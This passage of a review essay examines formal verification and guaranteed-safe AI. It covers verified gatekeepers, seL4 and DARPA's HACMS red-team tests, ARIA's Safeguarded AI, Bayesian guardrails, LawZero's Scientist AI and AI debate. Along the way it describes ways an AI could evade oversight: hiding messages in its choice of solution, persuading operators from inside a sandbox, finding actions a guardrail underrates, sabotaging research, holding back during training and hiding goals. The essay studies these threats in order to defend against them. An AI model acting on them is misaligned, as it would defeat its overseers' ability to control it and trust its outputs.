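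Above all, they want AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. There are about $7\times10^{240}$ prompts of 100 characters at 8 bits each, so the question is decidable, but nobody could answer it this way.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A judge function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a default output known to pass. The system's final output then passes the check on every input, whatever the network does. An agent that runs the network in a loop might never stop, so they also propose ending the loop after a fixed number of steps.

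The proof that this works is almost trivial, but Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical problem. A judge that inspects outputs one at a time could also approve a series of messages that are harmful only in combination.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted systems. They expected people to want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which they thought would require a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input. But the restriction can apply to what the AI submits without restricting the AI itself. In a comment below Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Steve Omohundro points out that the gatekeeper in his and Tegmark's proposal checks only the proof that comes with each solution, so it doesn't restrict what the language model computes. Pérez-Acle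 gives a working example, the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe.

Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to proving one well-designed system safe. In practice, it means the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs, which programmers can often rewrite in a form it accepts. A plan to end an epidemic raises a different problem, because the gatekeeper would need a formal description of the epidemic and of what counts as harm.

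### From the proof to the world

In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars using a computer system that engineers had formally verified to be free of internal design errors. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses this success to show how narrow such guarantees are. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If verification had eliminated all of the software risk, the failure rate would have fallen only from 50% to about 40%.

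For any safety proof,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm}\mid\text{premises hold}) + P(\text{premises fail})$$

Suppose a proof lowers the first term to one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the specification or the world model leaves out something important. The upper limit on the chance of harm is still about 5%, and no improvement to the proof will lower it.

Tests of verified software show that the remaining faults tend to be in the premises of the proof. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and its author proved that the translation is correct. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts how John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. Regehr's team found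 no wrongly translated code in the verified part in about six years of processor time, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

A processor is far easier to describe than a human body. Dickson considers a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof of safety. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and a whole body for years to predict exactly what the virus would do. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

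Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct at both 20 degrees and 49. In the original model of the warehouse robot, the robot moves at most one metre per step, which was false on the wet floor where it slid across its painted line. A new model could allow any movement of up to two metres, which is less precise but covers more floors. The controller still moves the robot only if at least two metres remain before the line, so the robot never crosses it, whether the floor is wet or dry.

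Too much caution makes the robot useless, though. To allow for a slide of up to six metres, the controller could move the robot only when at least six metres remained before the line. The robot starts five metres from the line, so it would never move. Much of the disagreement about world models is over whether a model of something complicated can have bounds wide enough to be true but narrow enough to permit useful work.

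For viruses, Ammann would check whether any protein that a DNA sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. That requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. Ammann accepts that this check would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is unconvinced by proposals for proofs about biology. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists still can't identify about 40% of the RNA in humans. Even a perfect test for cell entry would miss other routes to harm, such as Dickson's example of a sequence that somebody inserts into human cells by gene editing. The specification would then be wrong even if the world model were completely accurate.

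Omohundro's answer to the DNA problem is to have a biosafety board list the sequences it considers safe and to make the machine refuse all others. This is the most convincing of the replies, because it involves almost no biology and the proof only has to show that the machine checks each request against the list. The board still has to decide which sequences are safe, and nobody could make a new one until the board approved it. The proof also has to describe the actual machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their machine has the same circuits as the one in the proof. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, and agrees that this works only if people can trust the hardware too.

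Ammann also wants monitors that compare the world with the model while the system runs. If the two don't match, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since the proof depends on the model being accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. But a monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch while the backup controller can still recover. Ammann describes designs that check at each step whether the backup could still take over safely, which means looking only a couple of steps ahead. An AI trying to deceive its operators might cause harm that takes much longer to become visible.

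These replies defend something weaker than complete safety. Ammann writes that the approach does not promise "100% safety". Ammann also considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Electricity grids and supply chains look more promising. Martinez Suñé, answering Dickson, says that a specification can contain probabilities, so a proof might establish that the risk of harm is below some limit rather than zero.

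Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that nobody can make a superintelligence completely safe, and concludes that the control problem has no solution. The best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which he thinks is not good enough when human survival is at stake. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his reasoning from a podcast interview. In their reconstruction, he argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that formal verification can get close to certainty but never reach it. He also argues that an AI that modifies itself could store part of its code outside the program, where a proof about the program would not cover it.

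A proof that holds for every possible input would cover stored code that the AI later reads back in, since that code is also an input. It would not cover code the AI had started running on somebody else's computer, unless the proof also limited what the AI could send out. Yampolskiy is right that certainty is unavailable, but his conclusion also depends on the premise that any remaining risk will eventually be fatal. That need not be true if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough.

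### What a verified kernel costs

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that has complete control of the computer). According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, an early version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or start-up code.

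Fisher and colleagues give larger figures for a later stage, along with the cost of several other projects.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | 35 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, and proving it correct took another eleven. The team spent nine more on improving its tools. At the same rate, a system of ten million lines would need 11,000 person-years of proof. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so the proof would have kept all of them busy for more than two years.

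The US defence research agency DARPA tested how useful such proofs are in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It hired a "Red Team" of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with full documentation and source code for several vehicles. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could take over a small quadcopter in flight by sending it a command to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

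The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language deliberately limited so that it cannot express every computation. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthorised sender. The Red Team had another six weeks and could not break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers put an unverified camera program in its own partition on the quadcopter, with seL4 separating it from the critical software. The Red Team started inside the partition with full administrator privileges. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing engineers set up an unmanned helicopter in a similar way, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February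 2017 flight in which the helicopter flew its course without its safety pilot touching the controls. Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 project reported that DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter in August 2021, and that they failed as well.

These are good results against capable human attackers, but DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out physical attacks. The proofs covered the barrier around the camera program, but the program itself was as vulnerable as before. An AI in such a partition would find it very hard to break out through the verified software, but it could still send its operators a persuasive message through a channel they had deliberately left open.

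Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the code on which the rest of the system's security depends, and writing that code and its proof together. They also found that a verified foundation can protect unverified parts that people add on top, which they compare to raising an old building to put earthquake-resistant foundations under it. This is a partial answer to Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning about adding safety late, since the researchers could leave much of the existing software alone but had to replace what was underneath it.

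### What changes when proof is cheap

Most of the effort on seL4 went into finding proofs, and AI has become very good at that. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours that month to find a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Progress on verified software has been fast too. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) tested language models on 423 tasks. For each task, the model had to write a program and a proof, in the formal language Lean, that the program meets a given specification. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks when it could search Lean's mathematical library and had up to 50 attempts at extending or repairing its work. Yao concludes that researchers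 need harder tasks taken from modern code, and notes that verified code is still rare in real products.

If AI could produce the proofs and tools for seL4 without human labor, the project would take two person-years, for design and programming, instead of 22. For software like this, that would remove most of the objection that verification takes too much work. Designers of a gatekeeper or a partition could also prove more about it and repeat the proof each time they change the code.

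A better prover helps less with large neural networks. Ammann and Omohundro agree that proving things about the weights of such models is impractical, which is why they want to check the outputs instead. A better prover also can't prove a false statement. If a model behaves dangerously on some input, the most a prover can do is find that input, though this would be valuable.

Making proofs easier to produce also leaves the undecidability theorems intact, but it changes which programs people can certify. Suppose a program tests an equivalent form of the Riemann hypothesis number by number and opens the safe if it finds a counterexample. No gatekeeper could have certified this program before November 2026. Now someone can supply the missing proof in a form that the gatekeeper can check. However, for any fixed set of rules, Pérez-Acle's construction still produces a safe program that cannot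 be certified under those rules.

The larger problem is choosing what to prove. Yao's tasks supply the specification, so the 95% success rate covers only the steps after that. Fisher and colleagues suggest that seL4 took more effort than CompCert partly because nobody can state briefly what a correct microkernel does. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves like the original.

A strong prover may make a poor specification more dangerous. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and it is much easier to write and prove correct than one that sorts. An AI that searches for the easiest program with a valid proof is itself optimising for the specification, so it would choose the program that returns an empty list.

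Checking a proof also doesn't catch errors in the statement it proves. In *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the preprints because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. A checker rejects a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, but it accepts a valid proof about a reward that has a plus where the designers meant a minus, the error that made Carey's robot ignore its operators.

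AI can help people write specifications as well as proofs. Ammann suggests using it to look for surprising cases that a draft specification allows, so a person can see what is missing. The empty list is the kind of case it might find. Ammann would keep the final specification and world model readable to people, because an AI that wrote them unsupervised could build in its own mistakes or aims.

An untrusted AI could also hide a message in its choice among valid solutions. If a thousand different programs meet a specification, the choice can carry about ten bits. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

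Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but not to transform modelling and specification until it was too late. The results of 2026 mostly concern theorem proving, so they don't test the prediction about modelling and specification. A good test would be whether an AI could produce a world model of a messy physical system whose stated limits held up when people tried hard to break them.

The same division applies to the theory of safe agents. Language models can already supply the proofs in Amin's self-modifying programming system. If Kwa and colleagues had formalised their example of a judge with thin-tailed errors, a proof checker would have rejected the wrong limit they gave. But it would still accept a valid theorem with unrealistic conditions, such as Nayebi's result for many rounds, which covers only extremely short-sighted agents.

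A commenter on Ammann's post expects advances in AI mathematics to help alignment research that is mostly mathematical, such as Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. An AI prover might extend Kosoy's regret bound from a finite list of possible worlds to infinite families, or show that no such extension exists. Either result would be useful, but someone would still have to justify assuming that the real world is among the worlds the bound covers.

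## Can guarantees be given for systems that people build?

The theorems about AIXI and corrigible agents describe theoretical systems. Since 2024, several researchers have looked for guarantees for systems that people could build. Most of them now want an upper limit on the probability of harm, with a list of the assumptions behind it, rather than a guarantee of complete safety.

### A number in place of certainty

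*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach its name. Its 17 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The evidence may be a proof that a violation is impossible, a limit on the probability of one, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing time grows.

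Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide a guarantee. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as driving conditions stay the same. But other people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and then the old figure no longer applies. The researchers also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

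Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each of the three parts by strength. The scales are separate, so level 4 in one column does not correspond to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
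| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses the AI's internal states |
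| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Level 6, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | Sound limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

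The highest level for world models is to use none, because a proof that assumes nothing about the world can't depend on a false assumption about it. A proof that a program sorts lists is one example. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 give only asymptotic guarantees, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

Two of their design choices respond to problems that theorists found in idealised agents. They require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "keep the temperature below 50 degrees" rather than "make as much money as possible", so that it has no reason to keep optimising. They also avoid having to predict exactly what people will do. The world model can list the actions a person might take, and the verifier checks that the system is safe whichever one the person chooses.

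One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model might consist of billions of numbers inside a neural network, which nobody could audit. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders see and challenge those beliefs.

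### A controller for a power grid

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the government, set out to test these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI. One of the first applications it proposed was balancing the electricity grid. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), balancing the grid cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

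Suppose a neural network adjusts batteries and power stations to keep supply equal to demand. This much simplified example, with invented numbers, shows what each part would contribute.

In **the world model**, the imbalance ranges from level 0 (normal) to level 10 (blackout). Each minute, it rises by one level with probability at most 0.2, regardless of the weather or what customers do. Otherwise the controller lowers it by one level, or keeps it at 0. Engineers would have to derive the 0.2 bound from a far more detailed model of the grid and the neural network.

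**The specification** requires that, starting from level 0, the chance of a blackout within a day is below 0.1%.

**The verifier** checks a certificate, which here is a function that gives each level $k$ a danger score:

$$V(k) = 4^{k-10}$$

The score is 1 at a blackout and a quarter as large at each level down. From any level between 1 and 9, the average score a minute later is at most

$$0.2\times 4V(k) + 0.8\times\tfrac14 V(k) = V(k)$$

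so the score does not rise on average. At level 0 it can rise, but by at most $0.6\times4^{-10}$ per minute. Since a blackout has a score of 1 and no score is negative, the chance of a blackout within $n$ minutes can't exceed the largest possible average score:

$$P(\text{blackout within } n \text{ minutes}) \le 4^{-10}\,(1+0.6\,n)$$

This limit is about 0.08% for one day, so the controller meets the specification. It rises to 30% for a year. If better equipment doubled the number of levels between normal running and a blackout, the limit for a year would fall below one in three million.

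A person can find the certificate for this example, but not for a real grid with thousands of changing quantities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann suggests training a neural network to find it instead. A small, trusted program would then check the certificate, as it would a proof.

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for this. If the model fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

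$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute. Over a day that adds up to 0.14%, which is more than the risk of a blackout within the model. Even though the proof is correct, the upper limit on the combined risk is about 0.23%, more than twice what the specification allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a monitor and a backup controller, like those Ammann describes in a reply to critics. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period, after which it would return to a safe mode unless someone verified it again. In this example, daily approval would give engineers a chance to correct the model, but it would not lower the yearly risk by itself, because 365 daily risks of 0.08% add up to about 30%.

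As in other verified systems, the specification is incomplete. It sets no requirement for who gets electricity, so a controller that cut off a town whenever demand rose would satisfy it.

### Why ARIA changed course

In 2024 ARIA committed £59 million over four years to Safeguarded AI. Researchers would use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", which would let other AI agents act only within agreed limits. Ammann describes a political aim too. A successful demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

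ARIA set aside £18 million of this for a non-profit organisation that would develop the necessary machine learning. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled that part of the programme. Dalrymple, who was then programme director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He had already thought the selection would probably end with no winner.

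The May 2026 thesis redirected the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, by then programme director, said the direction had also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims for "societal resilience", which means making software and infrastructure hard to break, whoever or whatever attacks them.

ARIA wants the tools to suit large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One planned component is a database that stores a theorem only after checking its proof. Another part of the work aims to help people inspect specifications and assumptions.

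The first applications are in cybersecurity, where DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that verified software could withstand professional hackers. Dalrymple's preferred example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He chose cybersecurity partly because software gives faster feedback than physical systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result.

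Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that although the approach is meant to work without blind trust in AI agents, its benefit still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as capabilities grow, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. A proof checker does not protect against a hostile agent that helps write the specification.

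This history mostly supports the critics' view of how to do research. ARIA now works on software that people can run and attack, and it wants results every few weeks. Hendrycks and Mazeika count proofs about existing systems as empirical safety work, so much of the new programme would qualify. The programme also relies on others to keep the AI agents reasonably aligned, and present methods for doing that come largely from experiments on current models.

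However, ARIA moved more money into proof, because better AI had made proofs cheaper to produce. Its second reason concerned international politics and has no bearing on whether a gatekeeper would work. The programme never depended on idealised agents, so its change of plan doesn't test MIRI's theory. The more telling change is in the purpose of the proofs. A verified firewall protects a power station from a dangerous AI but doesn't make the AI less dangerous.

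It is too early to judge the results. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has not yet announced which teams it chose in its first cybersecurity call.

### A guardrail based on the most cautious theory

The grid example assumes that engineers can write down a world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that a machine learn many possible models, called theories, and use them to decide whether an agent may take a proposed action.

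They compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the most pessimistic expert puts the chance of harm at 3%, the true chance can't be higher than that. But with enough experts, at least one will predict disaster from any given action, so the guardrail has to leave out the least plausible theories.

It does this by ranking the theories by their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If $I_t$ is the set of theories it keeps at step $t$, and $i^*$ is the true theory, then

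$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*) \;\le\; \max_{i\in I_t} P(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds at every step and for every action the agent might propose, provided that

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$$

where $P(i^*)$ is the probability of the true theory before any data arrived.

The proof by Bengio and Cohen's team resembles the one for the power grid. Let $W_t$ be 1 divided by the probability of the true theory at step $t$. Because the data come from the true theory, $W_t$ does not rise on average. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. Unless that happens, the probability of the true theory stays above $\delta P(i^*)$, and so above $\alpha$, which keeps the theory in the set.

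Suppose that three theories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the chance of an action doing harm is 1% under the first, 2% under the second and 50% under the third.

| Method | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Average over all three theories | 6.2% |
| Most cautious theory, $\alpha = 0.2$ (keeps two) | 2% |
| Most cautious theory, $\alpha = 0.05$ (keeps all three) | 50% |

A guardrail with a threshold of 10% would block the action only in the last case. The right $\alpha$ depends on $P(i^*)$, which nobody knows. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee would need $\alpha$ below one in a hundred million. Some extremely implausible theories could then block an action, much as they can with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

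This guarantee applies from the first step, unlike an asymptotic one. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations from the same distribution. It gives a tighter limit, but only after some unknown amount of data. Both versions assume that the true theory is on a countable list and has a nonzero starting probability. They also assume that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly, which is far beyond any computer if the theories describe the whole world.

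Their experiment was small enough to avoid that problem. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, and an unusually high payout made the machine explode, which ended the game. There were only 1,024 possible theories of how the payouts worked, so a computer could calculate the probability of each. Over 10,000 games, the guardrail prevented most explosions when $\alpha$ was close to 0, but it blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little more safely and sometimes a little less.

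In this test, the rule with the theorem had no clear advantage over the simpler rule. The results for both depended heavily on the threshold. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent looking for ways past the guardrail might find actions whose danger the network underestimates. The agent would again be optimising against a flawed judge, and a single mistake here could be very harmful.

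### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail is also useless if the system that estimates the risks has goals of its own. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to design a system without such goals, called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goals, and the means to act. They want to limit the last two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

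The central part of LawZero's proposed Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor. Given a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it returns the probability that the statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes that another program sort the training data beforehand into facts, such as measurements and proven theorems, and records of what people have said. If a person writes that they would do anything to stay alive, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it. A chatbot instead learns to continue the text and may adopt the attitude it expresses.

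The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards a prediction for what happens after the Predictor makes it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Scoring predictions against later events could accidentally reward this. The Predictor's score would instead depend only on a fixed set of data, which its answers can't change.

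The Predictor then acts as its own guardrail. Suppose a user asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely the answer is to lead to harm, compared with giving no answer. If the risk is 30%, the system returns nothing.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause harm above a chosen threshold despite the guardrail. A Predictor with a hidden plan would have to underestimate the risk in many answers in a coordinated way. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in training favours those few.

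The argument depends on how a Predictor's errors are related. Suppose that a hidden plan needs 100 particular underestimates, and that a randomly chosen Predictor makes each with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Then only one Predictor in $10^{100}$ is dangerous. Even if training accidentally made dangerous Predictors $10^{20}$ times more likely, they would still be one in $10^{80}$. But if a single habit, such as underrating every biological risk, produces all 100 underestimates, and one Predictor in ten has that habit, then one in ten is dangerous. Neural networks generalise from one question to similar ones, so their mistakes often come in groups like this. The theorem assumes that the dangerous groups are rare enough, and experiments would have to check that assumption.

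The theorem also covers only one kind of danger, a Predictor that develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse honest answers. It measures harm by the best estimate that the data support, so it doesn't account for hazards that the data don't reveal. The program that sorts facts from claims is so far only a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

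Many customers want AI that acts, but a Predictor only answers questions. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he had found a way to turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Wiblin reports that some critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as on paper, and that some think it might come too late, given how fast and expensive frontier AI has become. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would also need independent checks and operational controls. That seems sensible, because the Predictor's guarantee covers only some of the ways it could fail.

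### Rewarding honest arguments

LawZero rules out training on the consequences of an answer. Developers who want to keep rewarding models for good answers need a way to reward honesty on questions that people can't judge for themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested letting two AIs debate the answer. For example, one AI writes a large program and the other looks for faults. They narrow their disagreement to something small enough for a person to settle, such as which version of a library the program uses.

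A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding its mistake. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime, when both debaters know from a quick test that it is not. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't show which, because finding out could take longer than the age of the universe.

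Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each claim.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

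The prover receives more reward if it correctly identifies a large error in the estimator's probabilities. In the example with the prime number, the estimator can rate each of the ten claims as probably true while ruling out that all ten are true. The prover can't locate the factors either, so it can't find a probability to correct and receives very little reward for its dishonest argument.

An honest prover can always win if it knows the answers to all the smaller questions and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some fairly small $\rho$. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho = 4$. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has $\rho = 100$. Mathematical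 proofs are therefore a poor fit for debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a proof checker. When no stable argument exists, the rules reject true answers along with false ones, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

Their second theorem says that once training has roughly reached equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly. The proof allows the estimator an amount of computation that grows in proportion to

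$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where $q$ is the number of claims at each level, $d$ is the number of levels, and $n$ is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but the numbers can be enormous. With ten claims at each level, five levels, $\rho = 4$ and a target of 95% accuracy, the expression comes to more than $10^{22}$ calls to the prover, even before multiplying by $n$. The theorem also requires the prover to know all the smaller answers on all but about one question in 400,000, and it requires stable arguments just as often. Real training might need much less than this, but the proof doesn't show that it would.

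An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a company would have to show. They imagine an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre. Their argument, which they call an "asymptotic guarantee", is that a system that does well enough in training must be approximately honest. Someone still has to show that real training reaches that level of performance.

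| Claim | What a proof could contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has learned to debate about as well as possible | That good strategies exist at a realistic cost | Evidence that training found them, and that the AI did not hold back |
| Good debating means mostly correct answers | That the rules reward correct answers | Human judges without serious systematic errors |
| The AI stays honest in use | A limit on losses if training continues | Frequent retraining that works as intended |
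| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Little | A secure data centre and a limited task |

The first claim has the largest gap. An AI could keep training from changing it by avoiding certain honest arguments, which would then never be rewarded. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, but they list several ideas, such as training a separate model to predict whether the AI is getting less reward than it could.

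The last claim limits where the argument applies. If an AI takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are wrong, a hostile AI might choose which 100 those are. Buhl and colleagues accept this and assume the worst about every error. The company is safe only if no set of 100 bad actions could do unacceptable damage. That might be true of an AI in a data centre that the company keeps resetting, but not of an AI in charge of weapons.

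They do not think anyone could make a strong case this way yet, and the evidence on debate is mixed. In the experiments they review, debate helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text the judges had not read. It did not reliably help when debaters and judges had the same information. The July 2026 revision of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper still leaves open how to turn the new rules into training for real language models. It recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that a dishonest prover always faces an opponent that has had time to adapt.

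## Does safety work on today's models carry over to stronger ones?

Debate, guardrails and Predictors all depend at some point on experiments with existing models, because a theorem can't show what real training will produce. Defenders of theory raise the serious objection that a superintelligence may differ from today's models in ways that matter for safety, so a method that works now might fail the first time failure would be irreversible.

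### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of this reply is the "sharp left turn", which Soares described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and will then threaten the whole world more or less on its own. He predicts that, at the same moment, the good behaviour its developers trained into it will prove shallow and fail.

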